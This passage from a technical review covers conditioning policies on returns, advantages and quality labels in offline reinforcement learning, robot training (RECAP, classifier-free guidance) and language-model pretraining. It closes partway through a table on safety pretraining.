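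A return-conditioned model can fail at either step. If the operator requests a return of 1 at s₀, Bayes' rule leaves the action probabilities undefined, because every episode from s₀ earned 0. If the operator requests 0, both first actions fit the request equally well, and the model takes a₁ half the time. When it reaches s₂, it has received no reward, so the request is still 0. The model then copies the episodes that earned 0 from s₂ and takes a₀, so it never earns a reward.

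Suppose the operator could raise the request from 0 to 1 when an episode reaches s₂. A model whose input is only the current state would then take a₁ there and succeed in half of all episodes. Decision Transformer would still have a problem because its input also includes the history, which shows that the episode came from s₀, and no recorded episode that passed from s₀ to s₂ earned 1.

A neural network might still extrapolate, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on two versions of the problem with the moving point and a wall. In the easy version, some episodes go up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others go from the left side to the goal. A small network that took no history as input did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely and kept following the recorded path to the top.

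The hard version adds episodes that go right from the starting area. On this version, the small network did no better than filtered imitation, so its earlier success had come from imitation rather than from the return label. In the earlier version, every recorded episode went up from the start, so the network went up whatever return the operator requested, and this happened to take it to a place where the data contained a route to the goal. TD3+BC, a value-based method that is partly trained to imitate the data, also struggled with the hard version.

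### Correcting the labels with learned values

One remedy is to change the labels before training. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train CQL on the data to estimate the value V of each state. They then go through each episode from the end to the beginning and compute new labels:

return-to-go at step t = reward at step t + max(return-to-go at step t + 1, V of the next state)

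If the recorded return is lower than the estimated value, the estimate replaces it. CQL is designed to underestimate values, so in principle the labels rise only when the data support a better outcome. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

In the two-step example, V is 1 at s₂, so the label on a₁ at s₀ rises from 0 to 1, while the label on a₀ stays at 0. When asked for a return of 1, the network now selects the right first action. At s₂, however, the history still matches episodes that ended badly, so the network has to generalise from episodes that began in s₁.

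The method clearly helps in Maze2D, a benchmark designed to require stitching. In these tests, the agent earns a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | With new labels | With new, discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL discounts later rewards, but the recorded returns are undiscounted. CQL's values are therefore often lower than the recorded returns far from the goal, and the rule leaves too many poor labels in place. In the last column, both are discounted, which removes the mismatch, but Yamagata and colleagues had to use a different discount factor for the large maze.

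In another test, they removed the best episodes from a hopping-robot dataset. Decision Transformer never beat the best episode that remained. With the new labels, it beat that episode once they had removed 40% or 50%, and it performed nearly as well as CQL.

On the standard robot datasets with rewards at every step, the new labels did not clearly improve scores. The average across six datasets was 53.6 with the new labels and 55.6 without them, compared with 70.7 for CQL. These datasets already contain reasonably good episodes, so there is less need for stitching.

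Inaccurate value estimates can make the policy worse. When rewards came only at the end of the episode, CQL overestimated most states in one walking-robot dataset. The inflated labels marked poor actions as good, and the score fell from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL more conservative raised the score only to 46.9. On the other delayed-reward datasets, the combined method did much better than CQL, because it keeps the recorded return wherever the estimated value is lower.

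### Predicting the best available return

The request can also change during the episode. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze where the right request is 0 at the start and 1 at a crossing, as in the two-step example. Subtracting rewards cannot produce this change. Requesting 1 from the start may not work either, because no episode that began there earned 1, and the network's response to an unfamiliar request could lead the agent into a trap.

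Reinformer predicts which return to request at every step from the state and recent history. Lee and colleagues choose this return by sampling, but in Reinformer, Zhuang and colleagues train the network to predict the highest return in the data directly. They use expectile regression, which is ordinary regression with unequal penalties for predicting too low and too high. At m = 0.99, the squared error counts 99 times as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high. As m approaches 1, the prediction approaches the highest recorded return.

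For any fixed m, the prediction also depends on how common that return is. Suppose some episodes earn 1 from the crossing and the rest earn 0. With m = 0.99, the prediction is 0.99 if half of them earn 1, 0.92 if a tenth do, and 0.5 if one in a hundred does. In the last case, the network would still receive a request for a return it never saw in training, because no episode earned 0.5.

Liu and colleagues identify this problem and recommend quantile regression instead, which can recover the highest return exactly if the quantile is high enough for the data. They tested both kinds of regression in a maze. When 10% of the recorded episodes reached the goal, stitching succeeded with a setting of 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1% reached the goal, stitching required a setting of 0.99.

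Reinformer uses the maximum from dynamic programming but not the backward calculation. It can switch to a better trajectory when it reaches the crossing, but its return prediction at the start does not account for that possibility. In the two-step example, the best recorded return at s₀ is 0 for both actions, so the model would still choose the right one only half the time. An exact model given the full history would not switch even at s₂, for the same reason as Decision Transformer. Zhuang and colleagues report that Reinformer is competitive with value-based methods on D4RL and improves on earlier sequence models, particularly where stitching matters. Its success at stitching must therefore depend partly on the network generalising across histories.

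In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) vary how much history the model uses. The model estimates the highest achievable return for several history lengths, also with expectile regression, and uses the length with the highest estimate. If the episode has gone badly, a short history gives a higher estimate because it also matches better episodes that passed through the same state. The model then drops the earlier steps and can continue as those episodes did. If the episode has gone well, it keeps the longer history. After selecting the length, it draws a high but plausible target return, as Lee and colleagues do.

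On six robot datasets, Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL. Nearly all of the gain came from the medium-replay data, which mix good and bad behaviour. On the hopping robot's medium-replay data, the variable-length history scored 89.0, while fixed histories of 5 and 20 steps scored 62.6 and 67.6. Shortening the history everywhere would therefore not have produced the same gain.

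The average gain is uncertain because it depends on which Decision Transformer scores are used as the baseline. It is 10.9 points over Wu and colleagues' baseline but only 1.7 over Chen and colleagues' original scores, which average 61.7 on the same six datasets. Better evidence comes from training one model on the medium-replay data of four robots. The four scores totalled 276.4 for Elastic Decision Transformer, 235.1 for IQL and 191.3 for Decision Transformer.

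### A guarantee, and its resemblance to dynamic programming

Liu and colleagues supply the theory for these methods. Their basic algorithm requests the highest return recorded from the current state at the current step, regardless of what the operator requested earlier. They prove that in a deterministic environment, the ideal version of this algorithm does at least as well as any policy that, like Decision Transformer, subtracts each reward received from the requested return.

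Like Reinformer, this version looks for the best single recorded continuation, so it may miss a path that combines several. Liu and colleagues therefore add a relabelling procedure. Each pass goes backwards through every episode and replaces a step's label with the reward plus the best label recorded at the next state in any episode, if that sum is higher. In the two-step example, one pass raises the label on a₁ at s₀ to 1, which solves the problem. In general, each further pass lets the path switch trajectories once more. After H − 1 passes, the ideal policy is the best one possible with the actions in the data.

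This guarantee also requires a deterministic environment. In a random one, the highest recorded return may be due to luck, and requesting it repeats the mistake in the example of the gamble labelled as a success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's target policy can then be arbitrarily bad.

They distinguish their procedure from dynamic programming because each pass uses only existing labels, whereas the Bellman equation refers to optimal values that are still unknown. The difference is small in practice, since dynamic programming finds those values by repeating the same kind of step until it has covered the whole episode. The guarantee is better understood as showing how much dynamic programming must be added to return conditioning, rather than that return conditioning works without it.

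The experiments support this. On the nine robot datasets, the basic algorithm with quantile regression averaged 66.9 with a small network, compared with 58.2 for the best of the three fixed requests. Emmons and colleagues reached 71.7 with a similar network by tuning the request for each task, so the main benefit of the algorithm is that the operator no longer has to do this tuning. With a transformer, the average rose only from 74.7 to 76.4.

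In the medium AntMaze, predicting the best recorded return raised Decision Transformer's score from 0 to between 1 and 4. When Liu and colleagues also used learned Q-values to train the policy, the score rose to about 50 on the one medium dataset they tested. QT, an earlier transformer that uses Q-values, scored 59.3 on the same dataset. Choosing a better return to request therefore does not replace learned values in a long maze.

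### When the agent can collect new episodes

If the agent can act in the environment, it can create the missing episodes itself. In the two-step example, it only has to reach s₂ from s₀ and try a₁ there. This produces a complete episode from s₀ with a return of 1, and a model trained on it can follow a request for that return without stitching. Chen and colleagues suggest combining Decision Transformer with a strong exploration algorithm, so that the model memorises and reproduces the varied behaviour that exploration finds.

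Quark also collects new samples, but it has no trajectories to stitch. Its success at reducing toxicity is therefore weak evidence about learning long control tasks from a fixed dataset.

Even with new samples, the search can still go in the wrong direction. In the four-state world, about two of the first 1,000 random episodes earn 4 or more through s₃, while the chance that at least one of them does so through s₂ is about 5%. An algorithm that always requests the best return so far would therefore probably start by learning the worse branch, where it can earn at most 9.5. To find the branch worth 19, it has to keep trying a₁ at s₁ even while its best episodes all begin with a₂.

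## Labelling single actions by their estimated advantage

A return-to-go depends on everything that happens after an action, including later mistakes and luck. Advantage conditioning uses a narrower label, which records whether the action turned out better than expected in its state. Kumar and colleagues used a number for this in 2019, but most recent versions reduce the label to a yes-or-no answer:

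1. An engineer trains a value function V to predict, from each recorded state, the return that followed.
2. For every recorded action, a program estimates the advantage as the rewards over the next N steps, plus V of the state N steps later, minus V of the current state.
3. The action gets the label "positive" if this estimate exceeds a threshold, and "negative" otherwise.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and the operator then always requests "positive".

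Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and earns a reward of 1 for success, so a state's value is the chance of succeeding from there. One recorded attempt fails. With N = 1 and a threshold of 0, its actions get these labels:

| Action | Value before | Value after | Estimated advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the cup firmly | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | Positive |
| Knocks it against the shelf | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | Negative |
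| Steadies it | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | Positive |
| Lets go too early | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | Negative |

The return-to-go is 0 at every step, so Decision Transformer would give all four actions the same poor label, and filtered imitation would discard them all. With advantage labels, the firm grasp and the recovery still serve as examples of what to do.

This works only if N is short. If N covers the rest of the episode, the estimate is the recorded return minus V, which is negative for all four actions because the attempt failed.

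*RePO-VLA* (2026) applies the same idea to robot recordings that contain a mistake followed by a recovery. It labels the actions leading into the mistake with 0 and those in the recovery with 1, so that the policy does not average the two.

### Luck, stitching and wrong values

The value function averages over what usually happens after the N steps, so later luck no longer affects the label, but luck within the N steps still does. Suppose a robot occasionally uses a hasty grasp that saves 2 steps nine times in ten but otherwise drops the cup and loses 100. The grasp loses 8.2 steps on average, yet about 90% of its recorded uses get a positive label, because the label shows only whether the grasp beat expectations, not by how much.

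A Q-function avoids this because it estimates the average return of each action in each state. It would assign a low value to every hasty grasp, and to the gamble that averages −2.5 even when the gamble had won.

The value function also allows some stitching. In the earlier two-step example, no episode from s₀ earned a reward, but some episodes that passed through s₂ did, so V is above zero at s₂. Moving from s₀ to s₂ therefore has a positive advantage, and so does taking a₁ at s₂. A policy that sees only the current state would learn both steps of the best plan.

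However, V measures how well the behaviour policy did from a state, not how well a better policy could do. In the earlier four-state world, the behaviour policy's average return was about 0.11 from s₂ and 0.5 from s₃. A policy conditioned on high advantage would therefore choose s₃, although the best policy goes through s₂. Correcting this requires a Q-function trained by dynamic programming, or new episodes in which the improved policy visits s₂.

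The label is also only as accurate as the value estimates. If V is too high in a bad state, the actions that lead there get positive labels, and the policy learns to repeat them. Yamagata and colleagues had the same problem when overestimated values inflated their return labels.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a label when the model generates an output. It is widely used in image generation, where it makes pictures match a text description more closely. During training, the engineer hides the label in a share of the examples, so that one network learns both the base policy p(a | s) and the conditioned policy p(a | s, positive). Bayes' rule relates the two:

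p(a | s, positive) / p(a | s) = p(positive | s, a) / p(positive | s)

The left side is the factor by which the label changes an action's probability. Guidance raises this factor to a power w and multiplies the base policy by the result. The denominator on the right is the same for every action, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves

π_w(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · p(positive | s, a)^w

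With w = 0 this is the base policy, and with w = 1 it is ordinary conditioning. Larger values favour the actions most likely to earn the label. Suppose a robot has three ways to pick up a shirt:

| Grasp | Chance of a positive label | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the sleeve | 20% | 60% | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| By the hem | 50% | 30% | 42% | 33% | 1% |
| By the shoulders | 90% | 10% | 25% | 63% | 99% |

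Ordinary conditioning can make an action at most 1/p(positive | s) times as likely as in the base policy, which is 2.8 times here. With w = 3, grasping the shirt by the shoulders becomes 6.3 times as likely.

Many robot policies generate actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them towards an action in small steps. The network predicts the direction v of each step. Guidance changes this direction to v + w · (v_positive − v), where v is the prediction without the label and v_positive is the prediction with it. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining two policies this way matches the product formula exactly at each level of noise, but only approximately for the finished action.

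If an output's label is certain, p(positive | s, a) is either 1 or 0, and raising it to any positive power w leaves it unchanged. With a fixed scoring program, guidance on whole replies would therefore produce the same distribution as ordinary conditioning.

When a language model writes its first token, though, the label is still uncertain. In the earlier example with four replies, the chance of reaching a reward of at least 0.7 was 0.2 after "Because" and 0.4 after "Light". Applying guidance with w = 3 to each token makes "Light" eight times as likely as "Because" instead of twice as likely, which raises its probability from 67% to 89%. The mean reward falls from 0.77 to 0.72, because the best reply begins with "Because". Guidance favours openings that are more likely to get the label, even if they lead to slightly worse replies.

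### A guarantee of improvement

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, guidance cannot make a policy worse. If a new policy is proportional to the base policy times f(advantage), where f is bounded, never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, then its expected return is at least that of the base policy. f^w also meets these conditions, so the result holds for every w.

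The first step of the proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality. If two quantities rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Here they are an action's Q-value under the base policy and its weight f, scaled so that the weights average 1. The new policy's average Q-value is the base policy's average of Q · f, so it is at least the base policy's average of Q, which is V. Therefore, in every state, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the base policy is at least as good as following the base policy throughout.

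The second step uses the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one never lowers the expected return from any state, then following the new policy throughout doesn't lower it either.

The theorem compares each value of w with the base policy, so it does not imply that a larger w is better than a smaller one. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. If labels come from single recorded outcomes, the chance of a positive label may not rise with the true advantage, as in the hasty grasp example, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

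Frans and colleagues call their method CFGRL and tested it first on 17 simulated tasks with fixed datasets. They trained a Q-function by implicit Q-learning and labelled an action positive if its advantage was at least zero. They then compared CFGRL with other ways of turning the same values into a policy, including advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates every action with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. CFGRL had or tied for the best average on 13 tasks. On one task with demonstrations by a skilled human, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for AWR with the same kind of network. In one large maze, it succeeded only 75.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for AWR. The researchers ran each method four times, and many results varied widely between runs.

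Frans and colleagues point out that w should have no effect in theory, because this label is a fixed threshold on the estimated advantage, but they found that changing w still improved performance. This is probably because a trained network responds too weakly to the label, and guidance compensates. An operator can also try several values of w without retraining, whereas AWR needs a new training run for each setting.

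The second set of experiments used goal-conditioned imitation, which needed no value function. The label is a state that the episode later reached, such as a position in a maze, and the operator requests the desired position. An action's value is the chance of reaching the goal after taking it. This chance is usually strictly between 0 and 1, so w matters in theory as well as in practice.

Frans and colleagues fixed w at 3 and compared the results with ordinary conditioning, which is the same method with w = 1. Success rates rose on 17 of 24 tasks, fell on three and stayed level on four. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze, and from 13% to 37% in a task where a robot moves a cube using camera images. The largest fall was from 46% to 41%. Performance sometimes declined at high values of w, probably because the policy moved too far from the data.

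### How RECAP trained π∗0.6

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied advantage conditioning to real robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *π∗0.6* and call the training method RECAP. The vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for two arms at 50 steps per second.

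The value function is a separate network with about 670 million parameters. Each step gives a reward of −1, a successful ending gives 0, and a failed ending gives a large penalty. The return in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of the return, which is scaled to between −1 and 0. It trains on recorded returns, so its targets do not depend on its own estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could do better, but found their approach simple and reliable.

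In the later stages of training, N is 50 steps, or one second, so the advantage compares progress over one second with the usual pace. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 400 to 320 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50. If the prediction falls only to 380, the advantage is −30.

The label enters the model as the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and training omits it 30% of the time. The threshold depends on the task and stage:

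| Training stage or task | Share of actions labelled positive |
|---|---|
| First training on demonstrations | About 30% |
| Later training on the robot's attempts | About 40% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | About 10% |

The threshold is stricter for T-shirts because training on good demonstrations had produced a policy that usually succeeded but worked slowly, and a strict threshold selects the fastest actions.

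People also take over when the robot makes a mistake. Every action in their corrections is labelled positive, whatever the value function estimates, because experts are assumed to correct mistakes well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), by another group, reuses most of this method for a humanoid shop robot, with 25 steps of lookahead and 40% of actions labelled positive.

RECAP starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, the model trains on demonstrations with the label fixed at "positive". The robot then attempts the task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the engineers add all the attempts to the dataset. They retrain the value function and the policy, and can repeat the cycle. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained networks because Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent drift.

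A round of T-shirt folding used 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections. A round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The only round of espresso making used 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Compared with the model trained on demonstrations alone, throughput more than doubled for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and failures roughly halved. T-shirt folding already succeeded nearly every time, and its throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly became slower after the first round and reached twice its original throughput after the second. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration it made espresso for 13 hours.

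These gains combine the effects of the label, the new attempts and, for most tasks, human corrections. The best evidence for the label's own effect comes from T-shirt folding, where Amin and colleagues also trained policies with AWR and PPO on the same attempts. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP. The AWR policy succeeded fairly often but moved slowly.

In another test, the shirt's starting position often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of RECAP raised the success rate to 97%. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

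Amin and colleagues preferred raising the threshold to using strong guidance for two reasons. High values of w can push actions to the edge of the range seen in training, which makes the robot's movements too aggressive. Guidance on the movements also does not change the part of the model that generates tokens. Raising the threshold sharpens the policy during training. If 40% of the actions in a state are positive, conditioning can make one of them at most 2.5 times as likely, and if 10% are positive, at most 10 times as likely. However, changing the threshold requires retraining. They used w = 1 by default and values of 1.5 to 2.5 where these helped.

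They also acknowledge that the robot explores little, since it finds new behaviour only through human corrections and randomness in its own actions. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) address this by grouping similar demonstrations, giving each group a token that stands for its style of behaviour, and varying the token as the robot collects new attempts. In a similar training loop on four real tasks, this raised the success rate by an average of 6.25 percentage points, or about one extra success in the 20 trials of each task.

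### What the value function misses

RECAP's reward depends only on time and failure, so the value function mostly ranks states by how close to completion they look. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) point out in *DistAL* that a loose grasp and a firm one can get the same value even though the loose one is more likely to fail. They replace the penalty for each step with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image looks compared with the original training data, and keep the penalty for failure.

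On a simulated benchmark with altered lighting, cameras and layouts, this raised average success from 77.2% with RECAP's reward to 78.4%. Training on successful episodes without labels gave 74.8%. The improvement over RECAP is small. The measure is also clearly flawed, because a good recovery may look unfamiliar and a robot that does nothing may stay in familiar states.

In *GigaBrain-0.5M∗*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company GigaAI train a world model to predict both future camera images and values. The policy receives the predicted future as well as the positive or negative label. They argue that many different futures can count as positive, so a policy with only the label has to average over them. During training, they hide the predicted future from the policy 20% of the time so that the robot can also work without the world model.

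The method succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the team's own version of RECAP on the box-packing and espresso tasks. Better labels probably explain little of this gain, because the world model's average value error was 0.062, only slightly below the 0.068 of a network like RECAP's. The predicted images are a more likely cause, which fits Ni and colleagues' earlier finding that a prediction of the future guides a policy better than a return.

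### Wrong labels and weak labels

A label can fail because it is wrong or because the policy hardly responds to it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate these two failures in *ALIGN*. They trained policies for two real-robot tasks on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries.

Subtracting one value estimate from another can magnify their errors, and a small error near the threshold reverses the label. ALIGN avoids this subtraction by using a classifier that compares two camera frames and predicts whether the second shows enough progress to count as positive. The classifier learns from the order of frames in ordinary demonstrations. In the bowl-stacking task, it identified 79.2% of the frames people had marked as good, compared with 71.1% for thresholded values. With both methods, about 98% of the frames labelled positive were good.

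Part of this difference may come from the threshold rather than from noise. The value-based method labelled the lowest 30% of frames negative, but ALIGN's classifier labelled only 4.0% to 5.7% of the training frames bad. A rule that rejects 30% of such data will reject many good frames even if its values are perfect. RECAP uses a different threshold, labelling only 30% to 40% of actions positive in most cases.

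With the label written into the prompt, better labels raised success in bowl stacking from 50.0% to 70.0%, and in hanging a key from 26.7% to 40.0%. The researchers then kept these labels and changed how they enter the network:

| How the label enters | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Added once to the action's embedding | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Extra input token | 76.7% | 53.3% |
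| Added at every layer | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| AdaRMS | 90.0% | 56.7% |

AdaRMS uses the label to scale and shift the values inside every layer of the network that generates movements. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 trials, and the 95% confidence intervals for bowl stacking overlap (52% to 83% for the prompt and 74% to 97% for AdaRMS).

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) gives more direct evidence that policies can ignore the label. It compares the training updates a policy receives with true advantages and with random ones. The two pointed in almost the same direction, which means the policy had learned little more than the base behaviour. Such a policy makes nearly the same predictions with and without the label, so guidance would have little to amplify.

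ALIGN's tests also compare it with filtered imitation, on a robot that opens a wardrobe door. Imitating all the data succeeded in 34% of 50 trials. Discarding the 5.7% of frames that the classifier marked negative raised this to 76%, and keeping them with labels instead raised it to 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying the bad frames. Learning from them as labelled examples added five successes and cut the average time of a successful attempt from 51 seconds to 43.

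## Quality labels in language-model pretraining

Quark adds reward tokens to a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. By then, the model has already learned to write toxic text. Developers can also add labels during pretraining, so that the model learns how good text differs from bad while it is learning to write.

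### A token before every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Both numbers are tiny by the standards of 2026. A program scored every sentence of the training text, or every line of code. The researchers then put one of two special tokens in front of it, "good" if the score reached a threshold and "bad" if it did not. They tried this with three goals:

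| Goal | Training text | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | 1.95 million general documents | A classifier trained on toxic comments |
| Avoid personal information | The same number of general documents | A detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | A style checker |

Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. A forum page may contain one insult among fifty polite sentences, and a single label would cover them all. The researchers left 1% of the sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general language ability. To generate text, they started with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

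They compared this method with four others:

- Filtering removed documents with a low average score and trained repeatedly on the rest, up to the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training imitated the good sentences and lowered the probability of the tokens in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression imitated every sentence, with a weight of exp(reward/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a learned estimate from the reward.

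Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training with the tokens reduced this to 0.0011. As a rough check on general ability, the researchers measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a related code model for Python. Training with tokens was the only method that achieved one of the best trade-offs between task score and KL divergence on all three tasks. Filtering produced the best Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the tasks.

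The two weighted methods reduced unwanted text only slightly. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1. The weights therefore ranged from 1 for a harmless sentence to 0.37 for the most toxic one, so the model still learned to imitate toxic sentences, and no token distinguished them from harmless ones.

As in Quark's toxicity test, the same program supplied the labels and the final scores, so part of the improvement may reflect the scorer's errors. In other tests, the tokens did little damage to general ability. The labelled models predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than ordinary ones and did about as well on language tasks after further training. They wrote slightly less varied text and solved fewer programming problems. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only method that matched the ordinary model.

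### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels work as well when introduced late in training. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data and used labels for the rest. On the personal-information task, where lower scores are better, models trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for labels in the second half and 0.0023 for labels in the last tenth. The researchers concluded that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it.

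However, the model with labels throughout also saw ten times as many labelled tokens as the one that got them only in the last tenth, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels' timing from that of their number. Late labels were also at a disadvantage because adding new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, nearly a third of the last tenth. The researchers left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, then the usual method for tuning language models, because their runs with it were not competitive. Korbak's thesis concludes more cautiously that early feedback tends to beat feedback used only in supervised fine-tuning.

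Labelling all the data may also be unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Labels for ability

In May 2026 Cui and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Quark, used labels to make models more capable rather than less toxic. Their judge, a language model with 30 billion parameters, rates each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. It then gives an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. Each training document begins with either the critique or, in most of the experiments, one of five labels from "low" to "high".

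In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only the documents from one maths source and one code source, which made up about 22% of the training tokens.

| Benchmark | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
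| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The largest gains came in maths and programming, the subjects of the labelled documents. When the researchers instead started from a model that had already been trained on 95 billion tokens, the average was 53.2 with every document labelled and 53.1 with only the two sources labelled. They suspect that the judge's scores are noisier on ordinary web pages, so labelling those pages adds little.

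They also tested labels on a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 or 18 trillion unlabelled tokens. They then trained it on up to 34 billion more tokens of maths or code. For the model that started with 12 trillion tokens of training, labels raised the HumanEval score from 55.2 to 65.8.

The maths results at 18 trillion tokens are less encouraging. Training on the extra data lowered the model's MATH score from 77.6 to 66.1 without labels and to 69.6 with them, so the labels reduced the drop but did not prevent it. No experiment used labels throughout a run of trillions of tokens.

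### The cost of labelling and the choice of label

Labelling takes extra computation, so Cui and colleagues include it in their comparisons. They count six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token that the judge reads or writes. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on one token takes 45 billion operations. The judge uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs about 6 billion operations per token. The judge labels each document only once, however many times the model trains on it.

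With this extra computation included, the ordinary model needed up to 2.8 times as much computation as the labelled model to reach the same performance in tests on specialised maths and code data. On the broader mixture of data, the ordinary model never caught up in maths.

A label such as "high" at the start of a prompt might help even a model trained without labels, so the researchers tested the ordinary model with each of the five labels and with none, and reported its best result. On the broad mixture, that result was an average of 46.8. The labelled model averaged 53.1 with its best label and 46.8 without one, so training with labels helped only when the prompt included a label.

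However, the researchers chose the best label using the same benchmarks that they report. This flatters both models, but probably the labelled one more, since its scores depend heavily on the label. The next table shows this for models that continued training on maths or code alone:

| Label requested | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
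| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |

An operator who simply requested "high" would gain 5.5 and 9.6 points in maths but less than one point in programming. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top label, so the model had few examples of it. Programs written under "high" also more often depended on software that the test environment lacked. The rubric may also contribute, because it rewards good explanations and does not check whether code works. On the broad mixture, "high" still averaged 51.7, so most of the gain there did not depend on finding the best label.

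The "high" label also lowered the model's MBPP score at first, to 21.8, compared with 49.6 without a label. MBPP's tests call each function by an exact name, but under "high" the model tended to use more descriptive names, and 58% of its function names were wrong. When the researchers added the function's first line to the prompt, the score under "high" rose to 59.4, compared with 52.1 without a label. All the MBPP results above use the revised prompt.

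Labels helped much less in supervised fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from example conversations. Average scores rose by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. Developers usually choose these examples carefully, so most of the examples get similar quality scores and the labels carry little information.

On one dataset, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare each example with seven others to spread the scores out. They ranked the examples by the results and divided the ranking into five groups, much as Quark does. This raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1.

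### A warning tag inside unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a label to mark text the operator wants to avoid rather than request. They score web text for safety and insert a special warning tag at random positions in the unsafe passages. The tags make up 5% of an unsafe passage's length and never appear in safe text, so the model learns to predict the tag wherever the text seems unsafe.

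The tag's probability then works as a built-in safety score. A perfectly trained model gives the tag a probability of about 5% at the next position if the text so far is certainly unsafe, and about 1% if there is a one-in-five chance that it is unsafe.

At each step of generation, a form of beam search discards the half of the candidate texts with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest. Because this rule compares candidates only with each other, the search still keeps some candidates even if all of them are unsafe.

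The tag is only one part of the method. Maini and colleagues also had language models rewrite unsafe pages as educational text, turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and write moral lessons based on those refusals. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data. All the models later received safety training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on school maths. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

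| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
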